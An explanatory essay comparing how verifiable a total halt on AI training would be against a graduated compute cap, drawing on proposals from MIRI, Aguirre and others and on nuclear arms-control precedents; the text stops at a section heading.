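# Is a total halt on AI training easier to verify than a graduated compute cap?

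## What do a total halt and a graduated cap forbid, and what must inspectors check?

A total halt on AI training is a proposed international agreement under which states would forbid the creation of new advanced AI models. A graduated compute cap is a milder proposal that would let developers keep training models up to a fixed size, usually with stricter reporting or licensing as the models grow. Either agreement would need inspectors, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of cheating. Both would also rely on the fact that the most capable models are trained on very large numbers of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to make.

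Some advocates of a halt argue that it would be easier to verify than a graduated cap, because running any large group of AI chips would be a violation and inspectors would not need to find out what the chips were computing. Critics reply that a ban would push the work into secrecy, eliminate the legal industry whose records inspectors could audit, and raise the reward for cheating. A person can take either side of this dispute without a view on whether AI development should stop.

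The question became practical in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In its headline for *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), ABC News added that putting the agreement into practice is harder.

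Governments have not settled on a rule either. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. None of them limits training, so states that signed the compact and wanted a limit would still have to choose one.

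### What training is, and how to measure it

Current AI models are neural networks, mathematical structures of billions or trillions of numbers (called "weights") that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the computation that sets the weights. A program has the network attempt a task, scores the result, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. One complete job is called a training run. Post-training is the later stage, when a developer refines an existing model. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Much of what follows depends on the fact that the same chips can do both training and inference.

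The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second. A cluster is a set of AI chips placed or networked together so that they can work on one task. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour limits in FLOP because the quantity is objective and lets regulators act before a dangerous model exists. They concede that FLOP is an indirect proxy for danger and that better algorithms make any fixed limit outdated.

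Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), puts about 1,000 H100s at 10^18 FLOP per second, or 10^15 each. Chips seldom reach full speed, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), assume 50 percent of full speed in their cost estimates. At that rate, one H100 performs about 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes 1,000 chips about 23 days, and one of 10^27 FLOP takes 100,000 chips about 230 days.

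An inspector who can count chips can estimate computing speed in one visit, because speed depends on the hardware. Checking the total computation used to train a model means adding up the model's history, and the result depends on what is included. Aguirre would count a model's whole ancestry, so post-training adds to the original model's total, and a small model that learned from a larger one's outputs inherits the larger one's total. The count excludes trial models that a human looked at and threw away. An inspector applying this definition needs records of where a model came from as well as a meter on the chips.

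### From shutdown to high cap

A total halt and a graduated cap differ mainly in the size of the largest training run they allow.

The strictest design is a shutdown, in which states switch off or dismantle large AI clusters. The AI researcher David Krueger argues for it. A shutdown would also end large-scale inference, so the public would lose most of the AI services it now uses. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to prevent superintelligent AI, considered decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them. They settled on a more permissive agreement to preserve the safe use of existing models.

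A training-only halt lets clusters run existing models but not train new ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sketch a version for American companies in *How to pace the US frontier*. The government would order each company to use all its compute for external inference (serving outside users), leaving none for training. They regard it as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

MIRI's own draft sets a low limit on training runs. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen chips at half speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the cluster rule supports the ban well. But the same chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, so an owner could carry out a run that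 requires approval on a legal, unmonitored cluster.

High limits range from 10^25 FLOP, which Al Ramiah and colleagues use, to 10^27, which Aguirre proposes. In March 2025, no existing AI system had used as much as 10^27 FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, the 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, also sets its limit at 10^27, according to the comparison of thresholds in published proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

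| Proposal | Bans | Licenses, monitors or registers | Leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, temporary pause | All improvement of frontier models | No separate tier | Serving existing models to outside users |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Runs above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites; some AI research | Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Runs below 10^22 FLOP; use of existing models, on monitored chips if the cluster is large |
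| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Runs above 10^25 FLOP | No separate threshold | Runs below the ceiling |
| *A Narrow Path* | Runs above 10^27 FLOP; speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second | Runs above 10^25 FLOP; speeds above 10^17 FLOP per second; changes that make a model more capable | Activity below those lines |
| Aguirre | Runs above 10^27 FLOP; inference above 10^20 FLOP per second | Runs above 10^25 FLOP; clusters above 10^18 FLOP per second | Smaller runs, unless the system combines at least two of high autonomy, generality and intelligence |
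| Lifland and colleagues, compute shares | Spending less than 70% of compute on external inference or less than 25% on published safety work | Outside audits of how each company divides its compute | Use of the remaining 5% |

The 10^25 FLOP entry is less certain than it looks. Al Ramiah and colleagues give that figure as an example of an initial ceiling and say that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten class it as a ban, and Koopmanschap presumably knows what the first paper meant, having co-written both.

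The proposals' names are a poor guide to their contents. Scher and colleagues describe theirs as a halt, yet it has a free tier, a monitored tier and a forbidden tier, like a graduated cap with low thresholds. It would work as a halt for a leading AI company and as a cap for a university laboratory. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 Chinese model that was already somewhat behind the frontier, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues use the name "Compute Pause Button" for what is also a ceiling. Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path* as relying on categorical prohibitions rather than graduated restrictions, although it has a licensing tier that begins at a hundredth of its limit.

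The argument that a halt is simpler to police because any large cluster is itself a violation applies only to a shutdown. MIRI's draft bans large clusters outside monitored facilities but allows them inside, and a training-only halt leaves the big data centres open.

The compute-share rule in the last row of the table is newer and harder to place on the scale, because it limits a proportion of a company's compute rather than an amount. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies devote at least 70 percent of their compute to external inference and at least 25 percent to safety work whose code and results they publish, which leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities research. Because the safety work is published, auditors don't have to decide which research counts as safety. However, a company with a million H100-equivalents could still use 50,000 of them for capabilities research, enough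 at half speed to complete a 10^24 FLOP run about every eleven hours, and the allowance would grow whenever the company bought more chips. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure what the models can do and adjust the shares accordingly, so the rule needs capability tests as well as chip audits.

### Three jobs for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into stopping known sites from breaking the rule, tracking new chips, and finding hidden sites. The choice between a halt and a cap changes each of these jobs differently.

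A shutdown has its clearest advantage at known sites. At a declared site, one that the owner has reported and that inspectors may visit or monitor, inspectors would have to confirm only that the chips are off or gone. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable fallback when other monitoring leaves doubt, since an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point. A training-only halt is harder to verify because inspectors have to tell training from inference. This requires workload verification, which means checking what the chips at a known site are computing, for instance by measuring power and network traffic or by rerunning declared jobs. Under a cap, inspectors must also establish how large each run is and whether a developer has split one forbidden run into many permitted ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that developers can evade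 limits enforced chip by chip in this way.

New chips pose much the same verification problem under a total halt as under a graduated cap. A single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even if the legal limit is low, because there are so few factories, and in the worst case states could stop production. Stopping production would be less disruptive under a total halt, because there would be little lawful demand for the chips.

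Inspectors must also look for hidden sites, which are facilities their owners have not disclosed. A lower compute threshold lets a smaller site break the rule. With chips running at half speed, a violator would need about 63,000 H100-equivalents to exceed 10^27 FLOP within a year, but only 63 to exceed 10^24. Inspectors are unlikely to find sites below a certain size, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first of the three inspection jobs to become unmanageable as the threshold falls. Stricter rules are therefore harder to verify in this respect, however clearly they are worded.

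Their scheme covers hardware only, whereas Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, since better algorithms could otherwise make small legal runs as dangerous as large illegal ones. They think thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Inspectors would also have to confirm that permitted medium-sized runs use only approved methods. A plain ceiling on compute requires neither check, but it doesn't restrict improvements to algorithms.

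### What "easier to verify" can mean

"Easier to verify" can mean any of five things, and a rule can be easier to verify in one sense and harder in another.

In the plainest sense, "easier to verify" means that inspectors have fewer sites, chips, runs and people to check, and fewer facts to establish about each. For a shutdown, they must establish one fact about each declared site. Under MIRI's draft they must establish several, but the draft exempts computers in clusters below a certain size, and a high cap wouldn't cover those computers either.

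*Less intrusion* means that inspectors see less of what a company or an army would rather keep private. Aguirre thinks automatic reports from the chips could be enough, without direct access to data or models. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first, and list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. The compute-share rule would give outside auditors extensive access to companies' internal operations.

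*Fewer false alarms* means that inspectors mistake lawful activity for a violation less often. If 1,000 large data centres operate legally and a test wrongly flags 1 percent of them, each round of testing produces about ten false accusations, any of which could turn into a diplomatic dispute. Closing the legal data centres would prevent most of these accusations, but a halt on training alone would leave those data centres open.

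The measure closest to safety is a *smaller undetected violation*, meaning that someone could finish only a smaller training run before inspectors found out. The size of the run must be measured in FLOP, because counting only breaches of the rule would automatically favour the laxest rule, which has the fewest breaches to miss. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would produce an equally capable model under either rule, but it exceeds MIRI's limit a hundredfold and stays below Aguirre's ceiling, where the offence would be failing to register it.

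Finally, a halt gives *earlier warning*. A run on 100,000 chips that will exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP stays under it for the first 230 days, but violates a training-only halt from the first hour. Aguirre would narrow this gap by having developers register any run they expect to pass 10^25 FLOP, though a developer who means to cheat can lie about the run's final size. The value of a warning depends on the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to reach a dangerous capability after deciding to cheat. Scher and colleagues concede that their own draft is weak on this measure, because a country that still had its chips might break out quickly, while one that had given up both its chips and the means of making them might need a decade or more to rebuild.

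## Why would a near-zero limit make cheating easier to recognise?

David Krueger's case for a shutdown begins with how much inspectors would have to establish under any milder rule. Krueger is a former Cambridge professor who spent six months helping to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* (2026), he argues that anyone who thinks a halt would be too hard to enforce should expect the alternatives to be harder.

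Krueger uses "stopping" to mean a treaty that dismantles the industry behind AI chips, which is the strictest kind of shutdown. He sets aside the difficulty of persuading governments to sign it. When a reader questioned this in the comments on a forum copy of *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it*, Krueger suggested imagining a magic wand that gets a policy adopted but doesn't control how people behave afterwards. He wants to know which policy would hold up best against people's reasons to cheat.

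Suppose that the United States and China agree to let AI continue in certain authorised directions. Each country then needs to know that no significant share of the world's computing power is going into anything else. Krueger expects trouble at every step:

1. The two countries must agree on a list of permitted computations. The simplest list allows existing models to run and forbids further training. But an existing model can become more powerful without training if someone gives it better tools, and a user may be able to break a forbidden request into permitted pieces.
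2. If the list is going to change, they need standards for deciding what to add. No set of tests can yet show that a model is safe, developers can design a model to pass particular tests, and the two governments may disagree about what "safe" means.
3. As long as factories make AI chips, someone must follow each new chip. If a shipment disappears, the country that lost it will struggle to prove that it isn't using the chips in secret.
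4. Wherever the agreement calls for a subjective judgement, the two sides have another chance to fall out.

A shutdown would be simpler, which Krueger counts in its favour, because it would remove most of this work. There would be no permitted AI computations to list and no safety standards to negotiate. With the factories closed, inspectors would have no new chips to track, though they would have to make sure nobody reopened a factory or built one in secret. Any large AI cluster in operation would be a violation, whatever it was computing.

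Some of these objections count against licensing more than against a cap. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must first report all its training code and data and estimate the run's size. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then confirm that the code uses only approved techniques and approve the run in writing. Either country can refuse. These steps give the two rivals a lot to negotiate and dispute. A plain ceiling on FLOP requires none of them, and Scher and colleagues point out that numerical limits in treaties prevent disputes about wording. Krueger's point about standards therefore applies to the licensed tier of a graduated cap, but hardly at all to its ceiling.

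A shutdown would also require judgement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They define a cluster by its total speed or memory, and machines count as one cluster if they share a building, have a fast enough connection or work together on a task. Negotiators drafting a shutdown would need a similar definition, but they could settle it once, and inspectors would apply it to hardware they can see and count.

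### Whether the chips are running, and what they compute

Krueger's argument is stronger for declared sites, because inspectors can tell whether a cluster is running far more easily than they can tell what it is computing.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two steps for verifying a limit on training. Inspectors first exclude computers that could not support a large training run, such as an individual's PC. They then check that the remaining machines are not being used for one. Under a shutdown, inspectors would still take the first step, but would then check that the remaining machines are off.

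A secret training run is much easier to detect from power use when a data centre is supposed to be off than when it is lawfully running. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts, or roughly a kilowatt per chip, so a data centre with 100,000 chips draws about 100 megawatts. Suppose the operator secretly sets aside 1,000 chips, enough at half speed to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. If the other chips are lawfully answering users' requests, the secret run accounts for about 1 percent of the site's power, and those 1,000 chips would have used much of that power anyway. The electricity meter is almost no help, so inspectors have to examine what the chips are computing. If the whole site is supposed to be off, the same run draws about a megawatt in a building that should need power only for lights and security.

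The meter would be less useful in a building that also housed ordinary computers, because those would stay on during a shutdown. Scher and colleagues want countries to avoid housing AI and ordinary computers together where they can, but don't consider this essential.

Checking that chips are off also reveals fewer secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a US–Chinese agreement to declare large training runs and warns that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. To verify a training run, an inspector must learn something about it. At a site that is switched off, the inspector learns how many chips the owner has and where they are, but much less about what a company or an army was doing with them.

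### How to confirm that a site is off

Scher and colleagues expect workload verification to fail in some places, so the MIRI draft already contains a procedure for this. If the agreement's technical body decides that current methods can't rule out prohibited work on some hardware, the owner must power it off. On-site inspectors, or other methods the body approves, must then keep confirming that it stays off. A shutdown would extend these requirements to every large AI site.

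Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country creates a register of the location, type and number of the chips in its clusters, how the chips are connected, and their serial numbers where they exist. It updates the register at least every 90 days, and inspectors can compare it with what is on the racks. Once the operator has cut the power, instruments that measure electricity, heat and network traffic would show whether anything had been switched back on.

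Inspectors also need to know that the chips are still there, because a switched-off chip still works and somebody could install it elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends security cameras, which are already standard in data centres, to help ensure that nobody tampers with the chips, removes them or interferes with the monitoring equipment. It also recommends checking that new AI data centres have no hidden rooms where an owner could keep an undeclared cluster. Under the MIRI draft, a country must give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction. Otherwise, an owner could write off 1,000 working chips as faulty and use them elsewhere.

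Inspectors already do similar work in other fields. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear facilities worldwide. They also note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. At that rate, 1,000 large data centres would need 2,000 resident inspectors, which seems affordable for an industry of this size.

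Under the draft, an owner doesn't have to switch anything off until the technical body finds that verification is inadequate, and the United States and China can each veto the body's decisions. Either country could apparently keep a doubtful site running by vetoing that finding. A general shutdown would avoid this weakness because every large site would have to be off from the start, without the body having to find anything first.

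### False alarms when cheating is rare

An agreement that works will have few violators, which creates a statistical problem for any test that inspectors apply to operating data centres. Suppose that one of the 1,000 large data centres in the earlier example is cheating, and that the inspectors' test catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest sites. These figures are made up for illustration.

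If a test flags 2 percent of 999 honest sites, it raises about 20 false alarms. The one cheating site, which the test catches 95 percent of the time, adds an average of 0.95 alarms. Only about 4.5 percent of alarms are therefore correct, even though the test is fairly accurate, because honest sites so heavily outnumber the cheat. Catching every violation would raise that figure only to 4.8 percent, so the reliability of an alarm depends mainly on how often the test flags honest sites.

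| Honest sites wrongly flagged | False alarms per round | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 10 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

The false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.1 percent, a twentieth of the original figure, before half of the alarms are right. Above that rate, a government that receives an alarm about its rival should assume the rival is probably innocent, and a guilty government can point to the previous false alarms.

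Testing the flagged sites again would help if the errors were random. After a second, independent test, an average of about 0.4 honest sites would remain under suspicion, and 69 percent of alarms would be correct, though the chance of missing the cheat would rise from 5 percent to almost 10. But if the test flagged a site because its lawful work looks like training, the site would probably fail again for the same reason.

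Sensors would make mistakes under a shutdown too. If they wrongly flagged 2 percent of the sites, inspectors would still have about 20 false alarms to deal with. But an inspector can settle each alarm by visiting the building to see whether the chips are running. If they aren't, the matter is closed, and if they are, that one site proves a violation. At a working data centre, the visit may only start an argument, in which the operator produces records but refuses the inspector's request for the code because it is secret. A reliable way to check workloads would reduce this advantage of a shutdown.

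### The missile treaty that went to zero

One reader of *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* commented that bans on nuclear and chemical weapons have been far easier to enforce than limits on how many weapons, or which kinds, a country may have. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a good test of this, because the United States and the Soviet Union came close to agreeing on a limit before they chose to ban all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

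The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at Reykjavik in October 1986 that each side could keep enough intermediate-range missiles to carry 100 warheads, with none in Europe. On 22 July 1987, Gorbachev instead accepted a "double global zero", which would eliminate both these missiles and a shorter-range class.

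The main Soviet missile, the SS-20, carried three warheads on a mobile launcher that its crew could hide and quickly move. Under the 100-warhead limit, the Soviet Union could have kept 33 of these missiles, so a photograph of one in Soviet Asia would not have shown a violation. American analysts would have had to find 34 and be sure that they had not counted any of them twice. After the treaty's three-year elimination period, a photograph of a single missile would have been enough to show a violation.

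Easier verification may have been part of zero's appeal, but the State Department's history doesn't give it as a reason for the change. Reagan first proposed zero in 1981, five years before Reykjavik. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) credits the Soviet change of position mainly to American persistence and NATO solidarity.

The INF Treaty's limit of zero still required extensive inspection. The State Department describes the treaty's verification rules as the most detailed and stringent in nuclear arms control up to that time. Inspectors checked the initial inventories, watched the destruction of missiles, confirmed that bases had closed and made short-notice visits for years afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) notes that no earlier US treaty had allowed American inspectors onto Soviet soil. Five weeks after Gorbachev accepted the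 ban, a Heritage Foundation report, *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), still called verification perhaps the most critical element of a new treaty. The two countries eventually destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to Brookings (2016).

One of the INF Treaty's most demanding provisions existed because a banned missile resembled a legal one. The Soviet Union could still make a longer-range missile with a stage that looked like one from the banned SS-20, so the United States won the right to monitor the factory gates for up to 13 years. Scher and colleagues say that inspectors could weigh large vehicles as they left and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory. Inspectors enforcing an AI shutdown would have a similar job at any chip factory that stayed open to make phone processors. Their job might be easier, since Scher and colleagues think AI chips are simple to tell apart from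 other chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits.

The INF case therefore supports Krueger's claim that a limit of zero makes violations easier to recognise, but it gives no reason to expect that a ban would need fewer inspectors.

### Nuclear tests: a limit and a ban

Governments have argued over both a numerical limit on nuclear testing and a total ban, and this comparison is less favourable to Krueger's argument.

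In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country monitored the other largely by recording the seismic waves from its explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report to the US Congress, explains that monitors must detect a tremor and identify it as a nuclear explosion. Under a threshold treaty, they must also estimate the size of the explosion, a task that caused years of trouble.

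Seismologists derived the formula for converting a tremor into a yield from American and French tests, and calibrated it for the test site in Nevada. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of an explosion's energy, whereas the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. Soviet explosions therefore looked larger than they were. In March 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Later that year, *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) concluded that failure to allow properly for the difference in rock had produced incorrect claims of Soviet cheating.

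Yield measurements also had random error, usually estimated at a factor of two, so 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above the limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. This did not show that either country had cheated, because if a country tests right at the limit, about half of its tests will measure above it.

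Large violations were easier to detect. A 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 kilotons or below, and the chance that three such explosions would all do so was about one in 64,000. The monitors could have caught a programme of large illegal tests, but they could not settle an accusation about a test near the 150-kiloton limit.

A compute cap could run into the same difficulty. An inspector who knows only how many chips a developer used, and for how many days, can't tell a run at full speed from one at half speed, which would use half as much compute. A developer who trained right up to the cap would therefore look like a possible violator. Negotiators could reduce the problem by treating only a clear excess as a breach, but they would then have to tolerate somewhat larger runs.

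The seismologists' problem could be solved with more access. In a method called CORRTEX, technicians lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. This cut the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.3, but foreign staff had to be at the test site for every explosion they measured. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the standard of proof had also become stricter. American officials had accepted a factor of two in 1974, but 1.3 became the acceptable level once CORRTEX was available, and many people suspected that the officials had chosen the figure to suit the equipment.

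Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Van der Vink and Paine record that the Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September. That was sixteen years after the original signing, although both countries had said in the meantime that they would respect the limit.

Under a comprehensive ban, monitors would not have had to measure yields, because any nuclear explosion would have been a violation. They would still have had to tell explosions from earthquakes, which seismologists could not always do for underground tests. On-site inspections might have settled the question, but they also created opportunities for spying. In early 1963, Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came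 from a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

Twenty-five years later, the Office of Technology Assessment found that the United States could confidently monitor explosions above 10 kilotons from outside the Soviet Union. For explosions from about 1 or 2 kilotons up to 10, it would need seismic stations inside the country and restrictions on other large blasts. Below that range, the Office saw no convincing evidence that monitors could identify a test by a determined cheat, who could explode a bomb in a large underground cavity and pass off the remaining signal as a mining blast. The cavity might weaken the low-frequency signal by a factor of 70. The Office concluded that there would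 always be some size below which monitoring failed, but that a ban could still be worthwhile if tests that small didn't matter much. A 1985 conference abstract, *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, called a verifiable comprehensive ban a contradiction.

Considering verification alone, the Office favoured starting with a limit that monitors could already check, such as 10 kilotons, and lowering it as they gained experience. This resembles the case for a graduated cap and reverses Krueger's order.

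However, a ban would not have made small tests harder to detect. Instruments would have missed the same one-kiloton blast under either treaty, but the 150-kiloton limit allowed a blast of that size at an approved test site.

The two nuclear cases also show that equally strict rules can require very different levels of intrusion by inspectors. The INF Treaty and the later Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty both set the limit at zero. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay Panda (2026) wrote with James McKeon, contrasts the INF Treaty's extremely intrusive inspections with the test ban's monitoring system, which works entirely from a distance.

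### Manheim's reply

David Manheim told Krueger in the comments on *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* that he mostly agreed, but then published a reply objecting to the treatment of stopping and regulating as competing options. He argued that treaties, domestic regulation and research deal with different problems and support one another. A treaty can restrain a race between great powers, which no country's domestic law can do alone. Domestic regulators can set audit standards, assign liability and enforce rules, all of which a treaty may need. Researchers can supply the measurements and definitions that both depend on.

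Krueger answered that he had not meant to set the two against each other, and he added a paragraph to his essay to make this clear. He thinks a halt would free countries to regulate AI according to their own values, with less fear of falling behind their rivals. He still believes stopping is probably a precondition for any regulation that would slow AI development significantly.

Manheim's point matters for verification because a halt would have to begin with regulation. Before inspectors could confirm that a country's clusters were off, its government would have to find them. Scher and colleagues expect governments to require owners to report their chips, search sales records, interview data-centre technicians and send in the police where they suspect concealment. A graduated cap would need much the same measures, so a country that already had them in place could carry out a shutdown sooner.

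Krueger's argument does establish an advantage at known sites. A declared data centre is like an SS-20 at a known base. Once the limit is zero, running it at all is a violation, and an inspector with access can confirm that without precise measurements. An undeclared cluster is more like a small underground test, which monitors must pick out from many similar lawful events. Krueger writes that locating the chips is "a problem in any case". A shutdown would ease that problem in the long run by stopping the supply of new chips, but it would not reveal where anyone had hidden the old ones.

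## Is a halt still simple to verify if data centres keep running existing models?

Under a training-only halt, a large cluster in operation does not prove a violation, because its owner may be lawfully answering users' requests. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research describes a case in which someone insists that the chips are only doing inference and other states need a way to check.

Governments might accept the extra verification work because so many people use AI. OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If only training were halted, these users could keep using existing models and would miss only future improvements.

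### Where inference ends and training begins

In principle, training is clearly distinct from running an existing model because only training changes the model's weights. Scher and colleagues use this test in the MIRI draft. They count any process that optimises a model's weights as training, including reinforcement learning, but exclude better prompts and other methods that leave the weights unchanged.

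Reinforcement learning makes training hard to distinguish from running an existing model. A developer gives the model many problems, such as programming tasks, and has it attempt each one several times. A program scores the attempts, and the developer then adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. While the model is writing its attempts, the chips are doing inference, and the work looks much like answering customers.

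Inference can account for most of the computation when a developer trains a model on its own output. By a common rule of thumb, generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. Suppose the model writes four attempts at each problem and the developer trains only on the best. Writing then takes eight operations for every six used in training, so inference makes up about 57 percent of the computation. With 16 attempts, the share is about 84 percent.

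Under a training-only halt, negotiators wouldn't have to decide how to count the attempts, because any adjustment of the weights would be a violation. Inspectors would still have to recognise an illegal run that consisted mostly of work that looked legal. Under a cap, whether a run was legal could depend on how its compute was counted. In the four-attempt example, a developer who counted only the training step might report 6 × 10^26 FLOP, while one who counted everything would report 1.4 × 10^27, which is over a 10^27 limit.

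Post-training is also a problem because a small run can matter. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, a tenth of its limit for new models, and applies it to any model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect many of these models' weights to be public, so they don't think anyone could stop people from using them. But they think inspectors could prevent large modifications.

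A lower limit makes sense here because someone who starts from a finished model doesn't have to repeat the largest computation. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about future methods that make fine-tuning much more effective, since inspectors might have little warning of such a discovery.

At 10^23 FLOP, the computation to look for is also very small. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform it in 33 minutes at half speed, or in a month with less than 0.1 percent of its chips.

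### Watching the site

The equipment for telling training from inference is still at an early stage. In August 2026, the TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described the people working on it as a small group of engineers. About 40 people attended a workshop on verifying AI treaties that *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Naci Cankaya) called the first of its kind. A broader meeting in May 2026, which covered several of the methods below, drew more than 100 researchers and engineers (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

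Human inspectors and cameras are the exception, because states could use them almost immediately, according to MIRI. They need a lot of physical access, but not necessarily access to code or data. Nobody can see what a chip is computing by looking at it, so under a training-only halt, inspectors would mainly protect the other instruments, for instance by making sure nobody disconnected a sensor or added a cable.

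Electrical measurements can reveal more. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart wrote that it would probably be difficult to tell what work a chip was doing from its power consumption if a state was trying to deceive inspectors. They were more hopeful if inspectors could have temporary access to the operator's code, because they could then record the power use of known jobs.

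In November 2026, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reported that an external sensor measuring the current supplied to a chip flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows containing prohibited training. However, the method depends on a reference recording, and if that recording is corrupt, the check can fail undetected. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, which means learning something about the lawful work. They would also need an extremely low rate of false alarms. With one reading a minute from each of 100,000 chips, an error rate of one in a million would still produce 144 false alarms a day.

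Limiting the speed of data links between machines could prevent large training runs as well as help to detect them. Machines that train one model together usually have to keep exchanging the adjustments each one calculates. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes, which is as much text as 300 million answers of 1,000 words. At 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the MIRI draft treats separate machines as one cluster, each exchange would take almost 11 minutes, and a run that needed 100,000 exchanges would take two years.

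Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The outside connection could carry text to and from users but not the traffic of a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach especially promising because it would need only minor modifications to existing technology and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. A group of this size could still run large models, since 128 H100s have about 10 terabytes of memory, five times what the weights of the trillion-weight model need.

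At half speed, a group of 128 chips would take 495 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^23. Slow links would therefore work very well for enforcing a high cap but rather poorly for preventing post-training. The permitted link speed would also need revision as researchers found ways to train models with less communication.

### Checking the computation itself

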